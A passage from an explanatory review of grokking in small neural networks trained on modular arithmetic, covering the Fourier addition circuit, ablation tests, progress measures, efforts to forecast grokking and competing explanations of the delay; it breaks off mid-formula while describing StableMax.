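According to the formula, weighting the neurons' outputs by u_k should give a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)), which the circuit then multiplies by cos(w_k c). For k = 14, the two largest terms are the product of the two cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product of the two sines, with a coefficient of −43.6. Together they come close to 44.1 cos(w_14(a+b)). The coefficients are nearly equal in size and have opposite signs, as the identity requires. Half of the cosine product is a wave in a − b, which doesn't help find the sum, and the sine product cancels it. For each of the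 ten lists of weights, a single wave in a + b explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

The logits themselves fit the final formula. Nanda and colleagues approximated all 113³ (about 1.44 million) logits, one for each combination of input pair and answer, with a weighted sum of the five waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The sum has only five adjustable numbers but explained 95% of the variance, so the close fit is very unlikely to be an accident.

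### Removing and replacing parts

A formula can fit a network's values closely and still miss something that the answers depend on. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the network with their approximations, or deleted them, and measured the loss again:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
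| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons given by u_k and v_k | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-wave formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten combinations makes the network worse than one that gives every answer equal probability. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raises the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 frequencies does no harm.

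They are also enough. When the experimenters deleted everything else from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, since the network already gave the correct answers nearly all the probability. If the rest of the logits contained another method that the network relied on, deleting it should have raised the loss, so it seems to contain mostly interference. The experimenters later applied the same two deletions throughout training, as the "restricted" and "excluded" loss.

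In a similar test, replacing the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The other 79 neurons kept their original outputs, so the test gives little evidence about them. A stricter test on the whole layer kept only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, which lowered the loss by 77%.

These ablations are unusual in that they cannot be done while the network is working on a single sum, because a wave in a and b is a pattern across many sums. The experimenters ran the network on all 12,769 pairs, then removed waves from the resulting table of values and calculated the loss. Nanda called this "a kind of weird thing to do" on AXRP and accepted that people might object. The method tests which patterns in the outputs carry the right answers, but is a less direct test of how the network produces those patterns. The weights give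 better evidence for that.

### From circles to an algorithm

Nobody predicted the algorithm before finding it in the weights. Tom Lieberum, a co-author, got a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm to grok and noticed that its internal values were surprisingly periodic. Researchers who plotted the embeddings of such networks in two dimensions had already seen the numbers arranged in circles, and plots of a neuron's output over all pairs of inputs had shown repeating patterns. Nanda recalls that this suggested trying a Fourier transform, after which only a handful of frequencies stood out.

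Nanda told AXRP that getting from there to the algorithm took a week and a half of "staring at the weights" and another week or two of refining. He stressed that the algorithm had not been obvious in advance, though it seems natural once one knows it. A researcher at DeepMind had independently come up with the same one.

The analysis took a few weeks, which is a lot of work for a network with about 227,000 parameters that does one well-defined task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that larger models would need automated methods. In a later review posted under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that the network had been unusually easy to interpret and that the techniques were very specific to modular addition. The Fourier transform was the right tool because modular addition has a circular structure, but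 most tasks have no comparable structure to suggest which tool to use.

### Other seeds, depths and primes

The evidence so far comes from one trained network, but Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more with the same set-up and different random seeds. Each had three or four key frequencies, and the sets were all different: {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. As before, removing the key frequencies raised the loss (from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11), and removing all the others lowered it (to about 6 × 10⁻⁸).

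The frequencies vary because nothing in the task favours one over another. If we rename every number by multiplying it by 2 modulo 113, all the sums remain correct, but each frequency turns into a different one. The network starts out with arbitrary symbols, so the two versions are equivalent for it. Its random initial weights may determine which frequencies it uses. Nanda recalled on AXRP that a direction in the embedding that ended up carrying one particular wave was already partly aligned with that wave before training, but was unsure of the details of the check.

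They then changed the set-up itself. For the networks that generalised, they again measured how much of the variance in the logits a sum of waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)) explains:

| Set-up | Networks | Key frequencies in each | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–90% of the table for training | 6 | 2–5 | 63.9–99.0% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% |
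| Dropout of 50% instead of weight decay | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% |
| Dropout of 20% instead of weight decay | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% |

Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised uses some variation of the algorithm. The results for P = 109 are as good as those for the main network. The formula fits the two-layer networks less closely, and some of them had also learned the task less well. The 63.9% comes from one network trained on 80% of the table, in which they identified only two key frequencies. That network gets more than 99.95% of the test sums right, but the formula misses over a third of the variation in its logits, so the evidence that it uses the same algorithm is weaker.

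The networks trained with dropout differed more. They used more frequencies, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few waves. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so the network cannot rely too much on any of them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed more training, or that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation.

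The modulus doesn't have to be prime. Nanda told AXRP that a prime only makes the analysis a bit cleaner. McCracken and colleagues later counted the frequencies in networks trained with many different moduli, including powers of 2 and other numbers with many factors. The count grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theorem suggests, and whether the modulus was prime made little difference.

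A version of the circuit also works for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had concluded that multiplication relied on a different, less interpretable algorithm, because such networks seemed to use all the frequencies at once. But multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁴, which is 4. The exponents, known as discrete logarithms, add modulo 6 here and modulo 112 when the modulus is 113.

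When the analysis used waves in the exponents instead of waves in the numbers, the embedding had only a few strong frequencies and the neurons again fell into groups. The network was doing addition on a circle, but with the numbers arranged around it in a different order. The earlier researchers had used a Fourier transform suited to addition, which made this regular structure look like a mixture of every frequency.

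## Measuring progress before it shows in test scores

Nanda and colleagues' network trained for more than 8,000 steps between memorising its sums and solving new ones. For most of that time, no one could have predicted from its accuracy or loss that it would generalise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) proposed looking for progress measures, which they defined as numbers computed from the state of training (in practice, the weights) that are "predictive of the time to successful convergence".

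Nanda and colleagues use "progress measure" a little differently, to mean a metric that changes more smoothly than performance, comes before the sudden improvement and is causally linked to it. The metric does not have to predict when the improvement will come.

### Hidden progress on parity problems

Barak and colleagues studied a task much like the one Pearce and colleagues used. The input is a row of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of k of those bits, which are the same k for every input. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits. A guess based on the wrong set does no better than chance, even if two of its three bits are right. Many kinds of network learned the task anyway, usually after their error had stayed near 50% for a long time.

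Barak and colleagues found evidence that training does not try sets at random until it hits the right one, although it looks that way. Random search would sometimes succeed early, and they never saw that happen in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which random examples the network saw.

The reason can be seen in the gradient for a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 and whose loss is −y times its output, where y is the right answer. The gradient on weight i is minus the average of y · x_i · s, where x_i is the i-th bit and s is 1 if the bits add up to zero or more and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, y · x_i is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, because x_i² = 1. If bit i is irrelevant, y · x_i is a product of k + 1 bits. When k is small compared with n, s correlates more strongly with the shorter product.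 For example, with five bits, two of them relevant, the gradient has size 3/16 on the relevant weights and 1/16 on the others.

The first gradient therefore points to the right bits, although the loss doesn't show this. Barak and colleagues call this difference in the gradient a Fourier gap. They used it to prove that, for even k, gradient descent can train a network with one hidden layer to any desired loss, given suitable starting weights and batches of roughly n^k fresh examples. In experiments, training also worked with one example per step, which the proof does not cover.

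They also proved that a long plateau can hide steady growth in the network's weights. Their idealised network splits the bits into k groups, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. With infinitely small training steps, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1), while the other weights stay at 1. For k = 3, w = 1/(1 − t) at time t.

If each group has 100 bits, w has to outweigh the random sum of the other 99, which is typically about 10. w reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.99 it reaches 100, which is enough to get every answer right. w grows throughout training, but the error stays near 50% for most of the run. For k of at least 3, the share of training time with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

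In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This change rose gradually while the error was flat, and it looked different in a network trained on noise. Computing it doesn't require knowing which input bits matter.

### Restricted and excluded loss

For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had no such theory and derived their measures from the circuit they had found. They repeated the two deletions they had tried on the finished network's logits, this time on checkpoints from earlier in training.

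Each of the five key frequencies has four products of a wave in a and a wave in b. To calculate the restricted loss, the experimenters kept these 20 products and a constant, set everything else to zero, and measured the loss. To calculate the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training data alone.

A memorised answer should survive the deletion of the 20 products of waves that the Fourier addition circuit relies on. In its simplest form, a memorised answer is a spike at one pair of inputs, and its strength (measured as the sum of squares) is spread equally over all 12,769 products. The 20 products hold 0.16% of that strength, so deleting them lowers a spike of height 1 to about 0.998. The same deletion destroys the Fourier addition circuit's answers, because the circuit puts nearly everything useful into those 20 products.

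The excluded loss should therefore be close to the ordinary training loss if the network relies on memorisation, and far higher if it relies on the circuit. This assumes that real memorisation is spread out as a collection of spikes would be, which is plausible but hard to check while nobody knows in detail how the network memorises.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases. They measure training time in epochs, or passes through the training data. In this run, each epoch is one step.

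| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | low |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Test accuracy | low | low | jumps to nearly 100% |

During memorisation, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is fitting the training data without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the training loss hardly changes but the excluded loss rises, so the network increasingly depends on the circuit for its correct training answers. The restricted loss starts to fall in the same period.

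Surprisingly, test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the network loses what it had memorised, rather than earlier, when the circuit forms. This is probably because the memorised part adds interference to the logits for new sums. The restricted loss excludes this interference, so it can improve before the test loss does.

The experimenters also tracked the Gini coefficient and the sum of the squared weights. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, here measures how unevenly strength is distributed over the frequencies in a matrix. It would be 0 if all 56 frequencies were equally strong, and about 0.91 if five shared all the strength equally. It was fairly flat during memorisation and rose sharply in cleanup, both in the embedding and in the matrix from neurons to logits. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and faster in cleanup,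 which fits the idea that weight decay removes the memorised part once the circuit has made it redundant.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured both losses in 29 transformers of the same design, trained on addition modulo 97. Three thousand steps before the networks reached 95% test accuracy, their average test accuracy was 16%, but the restricted loss had already fallen to 2.09, compared with 4.57 for guessing evenly among the 97 possible answers. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before the networks reached 95%, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps before that point.

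The phases occur in the same order as in the original run, but they overlap more. Much of the rise in excluded loss came while test accuracy was already climbing, whereas in the original run it came before the test loss changed. Mehendale and Chopra also treat the rise as a sign of cleanup, while Nanda and colleagues attribute it to circuit formation. The boundaries between the phases are therefore less firm than they appear when given as exact epochs.

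### Gradual change and advance warning

These results are good evidence that the network changed gradually inside while its test accuracy stayed low, but they do not show that an observer could have detected the change at the time. Computing either loss requires the key frequencies, which the experimenters read off the finished network. At epoch 5,000, an observer would have had about 3.8 million possible sets of five frequencies to choose from. Knowing the set from another run would not have helped, because the frequencies differ from seed to seed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

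Someone who already knew the algorithm could look for any small group of frequencies gaining strength. The Gini coefficient roughly measures this, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when test accuracy also jumped.

Predicting when test accuracy will jump is harder still. The restricted loss started to fall thousands of steps before the jump, but nothing in the theory specifies how low it must get first. Nanda and colleagues say they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the timing. Their measures satisfy their own definition, but they did not show that either one predicts the time to success, as Barak and colleagues require.

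### Measures that need no finished circuit

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, proposed two measures that don't require knowing the key frequencies. Fourier Frequency Density is the share of waves in a matrix that are more than half as strong as the strongest one, counting sines and cosines separately. It is low when a few frequencies dominate. Fourier Coefficient Ratio is the strength of the weaker of the sine and cosine at each frequency divided by that of the stronger, averaged over all frequencies. It is low when most frequencies are nearly all sine or nearly all cosine.

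In the embedding, the density fell during training on addition and subtraction. On multiplication it stayed at 1.0, its maximum, and the ratio fell instead. On ab + b both fell. An observer therefore needs to know which measure suits the task. The density might have fallen for multiplication too if the analysis had used waves in the exponents, since *The Discrete-Log Clock* found only a few strong frequencies that way. The measures also gave little warning, because their turning points almost coincided with the point where accuracy levelled off.

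Mehendale and Chopra tested a related measure, the Fourier inverse participation ratio, which tracks how close the weights are to single waves. It rose before generalisation in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never did. It would have seemed to be an early sign of grokking if they had looked only at successful runs.

Some measures look at how neurons share information rather than at waves, such as those in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024). Neurons are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic if together they carry information that none of them has alone. For instance, you have to see both of two coin tosses to know whether they match. The researchers sorted 250 neurons of a fully connected network into ten groups and searched all combinations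 of groups for the most synergistic combination.

With weight decays of 0.1 and 2, synergy peaked early in training and the network later grokked. With weight decays of 10 and 50, synergy was lower and the network did not grok. The comparison covers few settings, and Clauw and colleagues say the hypothesis needs testing on more models and with statistical tests.

Another general candidate is the local learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Near the current weights, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε decreases. A low λ means that many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, so the solution is simple in that sense. Defining λ requires no knowledge of circuits, but *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes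 measuring it as "extremely non-trivial". Researchers estimate it by sampling weights around the current ones, with settings they have to tune. Howe (2026) notes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that earlier work used λ to identify stages of training in retrospect.

### Predicting whether and when a network will grok

A useful forecast has to predict generalisation early, without also predicting it for runs that never generalise. Howe complains that earlier studies offered warning signs without measuring both how early they appeared and how often they gave false alarms.

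Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, used only the training loss to predict grokking. They trained two-layer transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. A map of oscillation strength across these settings resembled a map of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. This could save a lot of computing time when searching for settings that work. But the method predicts whether a network will generalise within 10,000 steps, not when, and the evidence is mostly this visual similarity. They also counted every run that generalised as grokking, whether or not there was a delay.

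Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, did predict the timing, using the sum of squared weights V:

```
delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2 κ η λ)
```

V_mem is the sum when the network has just memorised its data, V* is the level at which test accuracy jumps, η is the learning rate and λ now stands for the weight decay. The factor κ corrects for the AdamW optimiser and is about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. The formula contains a logarithm because weight decay removes a roughly constant fraction of V per step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a tenfold fall in V would take about 4,800 steps.

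Truong and colleagues chose κ and V* using one combination of settings, then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Delays differ by about 20% even between runs with identical settings, so the predictions could hardly be more accurate. The method forecasts when grokking will occur, but it requires completed runs of a similar network because κ ranged from 0.175 to 0.37 across architectures. It uses nothing learned from reverse-engineering the circuit.

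*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) presents an alarm that monitors the probabilities a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples. It fits a simple linear model to how these probabilities change, and goes off when the fit is much worse than usual. On new seeds, the alarm went off in four of five runs that grokked, typically 1,068 steps before grokking, but also in six of twelve runs that did not grok. On another group of seeds, it detected none of the runs that grokked.

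Some studies include too few failed runs to show how often such false alarms occur. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that a measure of the loss landscape rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions. Only one of the study's 13 runs failed to grok, so only that run could have produced a false alarm.

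Howe ran a much larger test, with 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. On the images, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. It lost most of this advantage when interventions changed how the weights developed during training, and thresholds fitted to one kind of task did not work on the other. In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before generalising. Howe had more success forecasting one ability in small language models, an ability whose precursor was already known.

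### Rank compression as a late signal

A measure can track grokking closely because it is a consequence of grokking, not a cause. Mehendale and Chopra examined effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. A matrix with k equally strong directions and no others has an effective rank of k. Earlier researchers had seen effective rank fall around the time of grokking, and some proposed that pressure towards simpler, low-rank solutions causes grokking. This is plausible because a circuit with a few frequencies needs few directions.

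All 29 transformers in the study memorised the training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of W_in, the matrix leading into the neurons, fell most steeply about 900 steps after a model reached 95%, however late that was. The sharp drop began before that point, but in 28 of the 29 runs test accuracy had already reached 10% by then, so someone watching test accuracy would have noticed the change before someone watching the effective rank.

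Timing alone does not settle what causes what, so Mehendale and Chopra also forced matrices to have low rank from the start. They wrote a matrix as a product AB of two narrower ones, whose width r limits the rank. The finished networks need only about 13 directions in W_in and 8 in the embedding W_E, so limits of 16 or more leave enough room for the solution. If compression drove grokking, such limits should help:

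| Rank limit r | W_in: runs that grokked | W_in: average step | W_E: runs that grokked | W_E: average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no real limit) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

For W_in, a limit of 32 made almost no difference, while limits of 24 and 16 delayed grokking and made it less reliable. Limits on W_E prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. The averages include only the runs that grokked, and each setting had only five runs, which may be why a limit of 24 on W_E did so much better than a limit of 32.

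The comparison in the first row matters because writing a matrix as a product changes training even without a limit on its rank. In an MLP, a simpler network, this alone made grokking seven to eight times faster. Limiting the rank slowed grokking, but comparing the rank-limited MLPs with ordinary ones would have made it look like a speedup.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, found that networks can also grok quickly without compressing their embeddings. They modified a one-layer transformer by fixing the length of its internal vectors at 1, using waves as its starting embeddings, and removing weight decay. The modified network grokked in all 25 runs, after about 770 epochs on average, while the ordinary version grokked in only 8 of 25 runs within 50,000 epochs. In a further 20 runs, the embeddings at epoch 50,000 were spread over about 80 directions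 in the modified networks and 23 in the ordinary ones.

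## Why generalisation comes late

A network that has memorised its training sums already gets all of them right, yet further training replaces the memorised answers with a circuit that adds. An explanation of grokking must account for what drives this replacement and why it takes so long. The main explanations differ most clearly in their predictions for training without weight decay, where experiments have given conflicting results.

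### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues of Google DeepMind point out that two forces still act on a network with perfect training accuracy. Cross-entropy loss rewards larger logits, and therefore larger weights, while weight decay shrinks every weight. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Their explanation has three premises:

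1. Some circuits memorise the training examples and others compute the answers. Both do well in training, but only circuits that compute do well on new examples.
2. Circuits that compute are more efficient.
3. Training builds circuits that compute more slowly.

If all three conditions hold, the network memorises first. Once a circuit that computes the answers starts to form, the network can produce the same logits with smaller weights by relying more on that circuit and less on memorised answers. Weight decay pushes the network in that direction, and test accuracy rises.

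They checked the logic by simulating two ready-made answer tables, with gradient descent adjusting only how strongly each contributed. With all three premises built in, the test loss fell late. It never fell when the generalising table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables grew equally fast. So the premises are enough to produce a delay, but the simulation can't show whether real networks satisfy them.

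The second premise depends on the amount of data, because only memorising circuits need extra weight for each additional sum. With few examples, memorising should need less weight than generalising. The difference shrinks as examples are added, until at some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues measured this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of the logits came from the Fourier addition circuit. For logits of a given size, the norm of the memorising networks grew with the number of examples, while the norm of the others did not depend on the amount of data.

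The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, which is called ungrokking. Networks trained on the whole table and then on only part of it lost the ability to do the removed sums if that part was below the critical size, even though the further training introduced no new examples. Accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of sizes. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The theory predicts this because the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

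Close to the critical size, the two kinds of circuit might coexist and give middling test accuracy, which is called "semi-grokking". The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, about 12–16% of the table, and at least six ended up semi-grokked, one of them reaching 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Nanda and colleagues had seen no generalisation in this range, but they stopped training after 40,000 steps.

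Ungrokking is the best evidence for this account, because Varma and colleagues predicted it before looking for it. It supports the claim about which solution training eventually favours, but not the premise that the computing circuits develop more slowly. The researchers do not know why these circuits are slower, or why the delay grows so steeply as the data shrinks. They also call their reliance on weight decay the explanation's biggest limitation, since some networks grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar bias, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

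### Weight norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the size of the weights alone. For each value of the weight norm, they looked for the weights that fit the training data best, then plotted the training loss and test loss of those weights against the norm. The training loss forms an L: high for small norms, then flat near zero. The test loss forms a U, with its lowest point in a "Goldilocks zone" around some norm w_c. A network that starts with a larger norm than this quickly finds weights that fit the training data, where the training loss is flat. Only weight decay, or something with a similar effect, then moves it towards the zone. If λ is the strength of weight decay and w₀ the starting norm,

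```
w(t) = w₀ exp(−λt),   so the zone is reached at   t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / λ
```

Halving the weight decay should double the delay before generalisation. Truong and colleagues forecast grokking with a formula of the same form, apart from a correction for the optimiser.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another, starting with weights twice their usual size, and the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to λ. But the task was regression, with answers counted as correct if their error fell below a threshold, and Levi and colleagues found that such a threshold can produce a delay by itself. Liu and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing. They produced grokking on handwritten digits by using 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and enlarging the initial weights. The effect was weaker on film reviews and molecules. They also nearly eliminated grokking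 on an arithmetic task by holding the weight norm at a small value throughout training.

The account does not easily explain why the weight norm should matter. In many networks, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies all the logits by c^L, where L is the number of layers. The highest logit stays the highest, so any set of predictions possible at one norm is possible at every other. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* and conclude that the explanation must lie in how training proceeds. In addition, some networks grok while their norm rises.

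### Lazy and rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained one such network in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. It had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the table, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. It grokked, and its weight norm increased.

They attribute the delay to "lazy" training, in which the weights move so little that the network's output is close to a straight-line approximation around the starting weights w₀:

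```
f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)
```

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives how strongly each weight affects the output at the start of training. In lazy training, these numbers act as fixed, random features of the input, and the network only learns how to combine them. With enough weights it can fit the training data this way, but the features may be useless for the task. In rich training, the features themselves change. On this account, grokking occurs if the network starts out lazy, its initial features suit the task badly, and it has enough data to learn better features but too little for the initial ones to generalise.

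Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a network that learns a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to D², while one that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D, so grokking is possible when the number of examples falls between these amounts. They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features barely change. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed it.

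The same adjustment, with α = 0.15, almost eliminated the gap between training and test loss in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. It also removed the grokking that Liu and colleagues had produced on handwritten digits, without changing the initial norm. This is strong evidence that large initial weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy, not because the norm itself has to fall. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) therefore treats grokking as the result of a poor initialisation.

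The account is less specific about when a network will leave the lazy regime. Kumar and colleagues give no formula for how long this takes, and they say the role of optimisers such as Adam remains poorly understood.

### Proofs of the delay

For some networks, Lyu and colleagues proved both that the delay occurs and that the change is sharp. They start from weights of the form α times a fixed vector, where α is now the size of the initial weights, and add a small weight decay λ. While the network is lazy, its weights are approximately

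```
θ(t) ≈ α exp(−λt) × (starting direction)
```

While the factor α exp(−λt) is large, a slight change of direction alters the outputs enough to fit the training data. The factor falls to 1 at time (log α)/λ, which is about t = 4,600 if α = 100 and λ = 0.001. After that, slight changes no longer suffice, and the network has to learn features. The theorem shows that, in the limit of very large α, the network still gives the same answers as a lazy one at any fixed fraction of (log α)/λ below 1. Shortly after (log α)/λ, it gets close to a solution that satisfies the basic conditions for the largest possible margin.

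The margin is how far the right answer leads on the training example where that lead is smallest, for weights of a given size. A large margin often goes with good generalisation, but not always. In one experiment, each example had 100,000 inputs, only three of which affected the answer, and the network had 256 training examples. The lazy solution spread its weight over all the inputs and failed on new examples, while the later solution concentrated on a few inputs and reached 100% test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues then built a task that suited the lazy solution. Test accuracy started at 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, the chance level, a drop they call "misgrokking". Late training thus favours a particular kind of solution, whether or not it suits the task.

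The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and smooth neurons, which excludes ReLU. Lyu and colleagues still saw the predicted pattern in a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97, where larger initial weights or less weight decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised, but gradually, and only as training time in their idealised units went from 10^100 to 10^10,000.

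*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses the same two stages. Training first converges quickly to the lazy solution. The weights that fit the training data perfectly form a high-dimensional surface, and in a slower second stage the network moves along it towards weights with a smaller norm. The training loss has no gradient on this surface, so only weight decay moves the network, at a speed proportional to its strength λ. This explains why weaker weight decay delays generalisation but barely changes how long the network takes to fit the training data.

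### Slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, looked for the cause in the optimiser. They repeated the experiments of Power and colleagues with Adam and no weight decay, and found a cycle, the slingshot, that begins after the network has fitted its training data. The weights of the last layer grow rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the growth pauses before resuming. The network's internal features hardly change during the growth, but change quickly around the spike. Without weight decay, grokking occurred almost exclusively when a slingshot began.

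Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size plus a small constant ε. When the loss is nearly zero and the gradients are tiny, this division can still produce large steps, which a larger ε limits. When Thilak and colleagues increased ε from its default of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots stopped and the network did not generalise within 500,000 steps. This links slingshots to generalisation, although changing ε affects every late training step and could influence grokking directly.

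Slingshots are not necessary for grokking in general. Thilak and colleagues never saw them with plain gradient descent, but Kumar and colleagues' network grokked when trained that way, and so did Gromov's networks in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers also grokked without slingshots, with the help of weight decay.

The spikes themselves seem to come from rounding. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that switching only the logit and loss calculations from the usual float32 (about seven significant digits) to float64 (about 16) removes the spikes. Nanda and colleagues had already found that reducing the precision of the loss calculation produced slingshots in a one-layer transformer.

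### Grokking without weight decay

Several of these studies include runs without weight decay:

| Study | Network | Loss | Optimiser | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | two-layer transformer | cross-entropy | Adam | grokked very late |
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer | cross-entropy | AdamW | memorised only |
| Lyu and colleagues | one hidden layer | cross-entropy | gradient descent | generalised gradually, extremely late |
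| Kumar and colleagues | one hidden layer | squared error | gradient descent | grokked |
| Gromov | one hidden layer | squared error | gradient descent | grokked |

In Nanda and colleagues' network the excluded loss did not rise either, so the Fourier addition circuit apparently never formed. Dropout could replace weight decay in their experiments, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Power and colleagues found that weight decay also helps when it pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of zero, though not quite as much. They concluded that a preference for small weights is only part of why weight decay works.

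*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this pattern to floating-point rounding. To calculate the loss, the softmax sums the exponentials of all the logits. In float32, adding 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Suppose the right answer's logit is 25 higher than each of the other 112. Their exponentials add up to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ of the right answer's, which is too small to change the sum. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient for the right answer's logit are both 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong answers can still receive small updates, but setting only the right answer's gradient to zero in an experiment stopped generalisation in much the same way.

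The logits get that large because scaling them up keeps lowering the loss once the network gets every training answer right. In many networks, enlarging the weights along their current direction scales up the logits. The researchers call this naïve loss minimisation and found that it dominates training after the network has fitted its data. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions. Most of each update therefore makes the network more confident in the answers it already gives. This delays generalisation, and may prevent it entirely if collapse comes first.

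They tested the two parts of the explanation separately. To prevent collapse, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows and shrinks more slowly, which they call StableMax:

```
s(x) = x + 1         if x ≥ 0
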